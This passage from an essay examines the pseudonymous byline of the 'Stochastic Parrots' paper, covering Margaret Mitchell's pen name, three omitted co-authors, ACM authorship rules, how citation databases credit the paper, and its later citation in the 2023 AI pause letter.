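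Readers of an anonymous text know that somebody wrote it but not who. A concealing pseudonym hides more, because it is an ordinary-looking false name that readers have no reason to suspect. An open pseudonym is an invented name whose bearer is easy to recognise, so the work still counts towards that person's reputation. Leaving a contributor out altogether can hide the most, because readers who see a complete-looking list of authors don't know to ask about anyone else.

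The byline included Mitchell under a pseudonym that people who knew her could recognise at once, while leaving out three colleagues who also worked on the paper. The acknowledgements soften the omission by disclosing that seven people did the work, but outsiders could not identify the missing three until Bender named them in September 2021.

ACM, which published the paper, defines "ghost authorship" in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as hiding a significant contributor to conceal a conflict of interest, disguise an industry backer's role or otherwise deceive readers about who wrote the work. By Bender's account, the three unnamed contributors were full co-authors, but the acknowledgements make it hard to accuse anyone of deceit. A company that uses a ghost author normally wants to hide its part in research favourable to its products, whereas Google wanted its employees' names off research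 critical of a technology it used.

### ACM's rule on pen names

ACM's authorship policy, approved in April 2023, two years after the paper came out, forbids anonymous authorship but allows pen names if the author gives ACM accurate contact information (ACM, 2023). ACM needs to be able to reach the people responsible for a paper if somebody questions its integrity. Mandryk (2023), advising the conferences of ACM's human-computer interaction group in *ACM Publications Policy*, took the policy to mean that ACM must have contact details for the real person behind the name.

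The pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell" would probably be acceptable. The byline includes an e-mail address for Shmitchell, and the conference's organisers almost certainly knew who she was, since ACM FAccT's call for papers listed Margaret Mitchell as one of its four programme co-chairs. It isn't publicly known whether Mitchell also gave ACM her own details.

The omission of her three colleagues is harder to reconcile with ACM's policy. ACM wants the byline to include everyone who qualifies as an author. It makes an exception for people it has banned from publishing, whom the acknowledgements may credit instead, but not for people whose employer objects. Mandryk also advised conferences not to let authors drop out once review has begun, and Google made its demand six weeks after submission. A strict editor could therefore accept the joke name but object to the omissions, even though they complied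 more fully with Google's demand.

The rules in early 2021 were probably looser. SIGCSE, ACM's computing education group, summarised the older criteria in *Authorship Policies*, posted for its 2023 conference. Authors had to contribute substantially, help draft or revise the text, know about the submission and accept accountability for the work. The summary does not mention pen names. At least one of the criteria, "substantial intellectual contributions", was in use by November 2021, when SIGARCH's *Best Practices for Reviewing Process* cited it. ACM published the paper with the pseudonym in the byline in March 2021, whatever its written rule was at the time.

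A false name could also hide a conflict of interest from reviewers. ACM FAccT bars everyone, including programme chairs, from deciding on a paper by someone who shares their employer, so Mitchell should have had no say in this one. The pseudonym is unlikely to have interfered with this rule. The authors had no reason to give the organisers false names when they submitted the paper in October, and the conference planned to announce its decisions on 11 December, six weeks before the Shmitchell name appeared in public.

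### What the name does to citations

Mitchell loses credit mainly in databases that match papers to people by name. Her page on dblp, a large computer science bibliography, lists three conference papers and a preprint for 2021. It omits the Stochastic Parrots paper because dblp credits Shmargaret Shmitchell as a co-author instead.

One of the three papers on her page, *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, is in the same conference volume as the Stochastic Parrots paper. It ends on page 575, and the Stochastic Parrots paper begins on page 610. The earlier paper lists Ben Hutchinson first among its eight authors and Mitchell last, under her real name. In the Stochastic Parrots paper, Mitchell appears under the pseudonym and Hutchinson is among the people thanked for comments.

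Scinapse, a search engine for research papers, puts a number beside each author it shows for the Stochastic Parrots paper: 22 for Bender, 21 for Gebru and 1 for Shmitchell. The site does not explain the numbers, but Shmitchell's matches the one paper written under that name. Scinapse counts 3,149 citations of the paper, and a program that added up Mitchell's citations by name would miss all of them.

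ML Anthology, another index, instead lists the fourth author as "Mitchell, Margaret" in its ready-made reference for Bender and colleagues. This credits the right person and helps anyone searching for her work, but it doesn't match the printed paper, and a reader who compares the two gets no explanation. It also leaves out any sign that she had to remove her name.

Wikipedia's article *Stochastic parrot* names Mitchell and gives her pseudonym in brackets. This is the best of the three solutions because it works for a reader who starts from either name. But the first reference in Wikipedia's biography of her, *Margaret Mitchell (scientist)*, credits the paper to Shmitchell without explaining that this is Mitchell. The AI Now Institute cited a tweet by Margaret Mitchell in one note on large AI models and the paper by Shmargaret Shmitchell in the next, so a reader who didn't know the story would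 take them for two people.

Many readers never see Mitchell's name or her pseudonym. Bender's web page, *Stochastic Parrots*, cites the paper as "Bender, Gebru et al", which also leaves out McMillan-Major.

Mitchell could perhaps ask for a correction. ACM (2019) has a policy for authors who change their names, for example when they marry or transition, but she has not changed hers, so it may not apply. There is also no public sign that she wants the byline altered. She can list the paper on her CV and expect people in the field to understand. The three omitted authors can do that too, but they have to rely on Bender's word, because no database has a fifth, sixth or seventh name that could be linked to them.

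### Did the byline work as a protest?

None of the authors has publicly called the byline a protest, so that reading is an interpretation, though an obvious one. Google told its employees to take their names off the paper, and Mitchell replaced hers with a slightly different one. She could have complied more quietly by leaving the byline, as her colleagues did, but then readers would have seen only three ordinary names.

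Mitchell literally complied with Google's demand, since neither her real name nor Google's appears in the byline. The acknowledgements still name several people who worked at Google, including Samy Bengio, but Gebru described the demand as being about who signed the paper as an author.

The pseudonym did less to distance Google from the paper, which was apparently the company's aim. Any researcher who recognised the name knew that a current Google manager had helped to write it. This was hardly new by late January, since newspapers had been linking Google to the paper for seven weeks. The byline probably mattered more in the long run, because people copy it whenever they cite the paper in full, even after they have forgotten the news stories.

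Readers who miss the joke in the byline learn almost nothing from it. BibBase, a reference management service, shortens the paper's fourth author to "Shmitchell, S.", which just looks like an unusual surname, and even the full name only suggests that something is odd. The explanation is one plain sentence about an employer in the acknowledgements. It would have been just as clear without the joke, but the byline gives readers a reason to look for it.

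Some people evidently looked into the pseudonym. Quizbowl Stats has a question from a student quiz competition that uses the byline as its first clue. The quiz writer explains that the co-author's employer had asked her to remove her name, but wrongly places the firings after the paper's publication.

The conference organiser USENIX (2026) now allows pseudonyms for researchers who would face serious personal risks under their own names, but at least one author must give a real name and the paper must say clearly which names are invented. The second condition would help readers who don't get the joke in "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The Stochastic Parrots paper easily meets the first condition but does not clearly meet the second, since its only hint that the name is invented is the listed affiliation, "The Aether".

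### An invented name on a paper about accountability

Bender and colleagues warned that synthetic text can enter conversations "without any person or entity being accountable for it". They argued that accountability matters both for whether words are true and for what they mean, and quoted the writer Maggie Nelson: "Words change depending on who speaks them; there is no cure."

"Stochastic Parrots" objects to text with no responsible speaker, which is a little awkward in a paper whose fourth author does not exist under that name. Critics don't seem to have pressed the point. The paper still had responsible speakers, because the other three authors signed with their real names and many readers knew that the fourth was Margaret Mitchell. Even under a silly name, Mitchell could answer questions about the paper, correct it and suffer for its mistakes, and a language model can do none of that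 in its own right.

This answer works less well for the three missing authors. ACM's current rules make every listed author responsible for the whole paper, so the four in the byline can answer for passages the others drafted. But readers can't ask the person who knows most about a passage if they don't know who wrote it.

The missing affiliations mattered more to readers, because five of the seven authors worked for Google while they were writing and the byline does not mention Google. The paper criticises a line of research that includes Google's own BERT and Switch-C, and its running example is GPT-3, which a competitor built. Some readers would have trusted the criticism more if they had known it came from inside Google, and others might have suspected Google employees of going after a rival. Readers were entitled to know in either case, and Google's demand kept the information from them.

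"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns about unaccountable text, and the list of objections that Bengio read to Gebru may be the closest example in this story. Somebody at Google wrote the list, but nobody would tell her who, so she couldn't question the writer about it.

### The pause letter

The byline appeared in another dispute in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society, "as shown by extensive research". A note to that sentence lists twelve works in alphabetical order, starting with one by "Bender, E. M., Gebru, T., McMillan-Major, A., & Shmitchell, S."

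The institute copied the byline correctly. But the paper was an odd one to cite for that sentence, because its authors had argued that language models work with the form of language without understanding it. Bender objected on Twitter almost immediately. According to Fortune (2023), she thought the letter fed the hype around AI while claiming to point out its dangers.

More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, and they had a serious case. They argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control, and that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to risk machines that might replace people. They wanted the laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They also asked for new regulators, legal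 liability for harm and a way to mark synthetic text and images.

The four listed authors replied on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Fox Business reported that they agreed with some of these recommendations and said they had themselves proposed marking synthetic media. That is roughly right, though in the paper they had only asked whether it could be done. They objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed the sensible parts. In DAIR's summary, they argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it, so regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

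Mitchell also criticised the letter individually. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and the letter does not define this. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." "Ignoring" is too strong, since the signatories mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but they did not mention discrimination, which takes up much of the Stochastic Parrots paper.

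Reuters introduced Mitchell as a co-author of the paper. Her real name did not appear in the letter's footnote, which also shortened "Shmargaret" to "S.", making the pseudonym harder to recognize. To object to the citation, she had to identify herself as the person cited, which she did by signing the statement in her own name. The statement's title referred only to the "listed authors", which avoided committing the other three co-authors to a public dispute.

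PC Gamer, citing Vice, reported that several of the letter's signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. Unlike "Shmitchell", which was a real author's pseudonym, these signatures used real people's names without their permission.

### The name in 2026, and where the fame came from

By 2026 Mitchell's authorship was no longer a secret, and both names were in use. In March, Mitchell defended the parrot metaphor on Medium under her own name. She wrote that people associate fluent language with intelligence and conclude that a fluent program must be intelligent, an error the metaphor was meant to point out. Bender's May post, *Stochastic Parrots*, addressed the common claim that she calls some model "just" a stochastic parrot, and explained that "just" places things on a scale. She also used the pseudonym as a nickname for Mitchell. Eryk Salvaggio,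 whom dblp lists as a co-author of Mitchell's on a 2025 paper, wrote her name as "(S)Mitchell".

It is debatable how much of the paper's fame comes from its ideas. Goldberg, who had criticised its focus on size, predicted in January 2021 that it would be very widely read, largely because of the controversy. The early press coverage supports his view. Bender's collection of articles on *Stochastic Parrots* includes two from 3 and 4 December 2020, seven weeks before the finished paper was public, and both are about Gebru's departure.

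In an essay for Startwords, a Princeton digital humanities journal, the co-author of a book on feminist approaches to data asked whether large language models were too compromised, ethically and environmentally, for humanities scholars to use. She wrote that the paper's release and the two firings had made her question how much of the change she had hoped for in data science was possible.

The dispute explains the later attention less well. The Future of Life Institute cited the paper for its discussion of risk two years after the firings. DAIR reports that the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrots" as its AI-related word of the year, and people can use that phrase without knowing that anyone lost a job over the paper.
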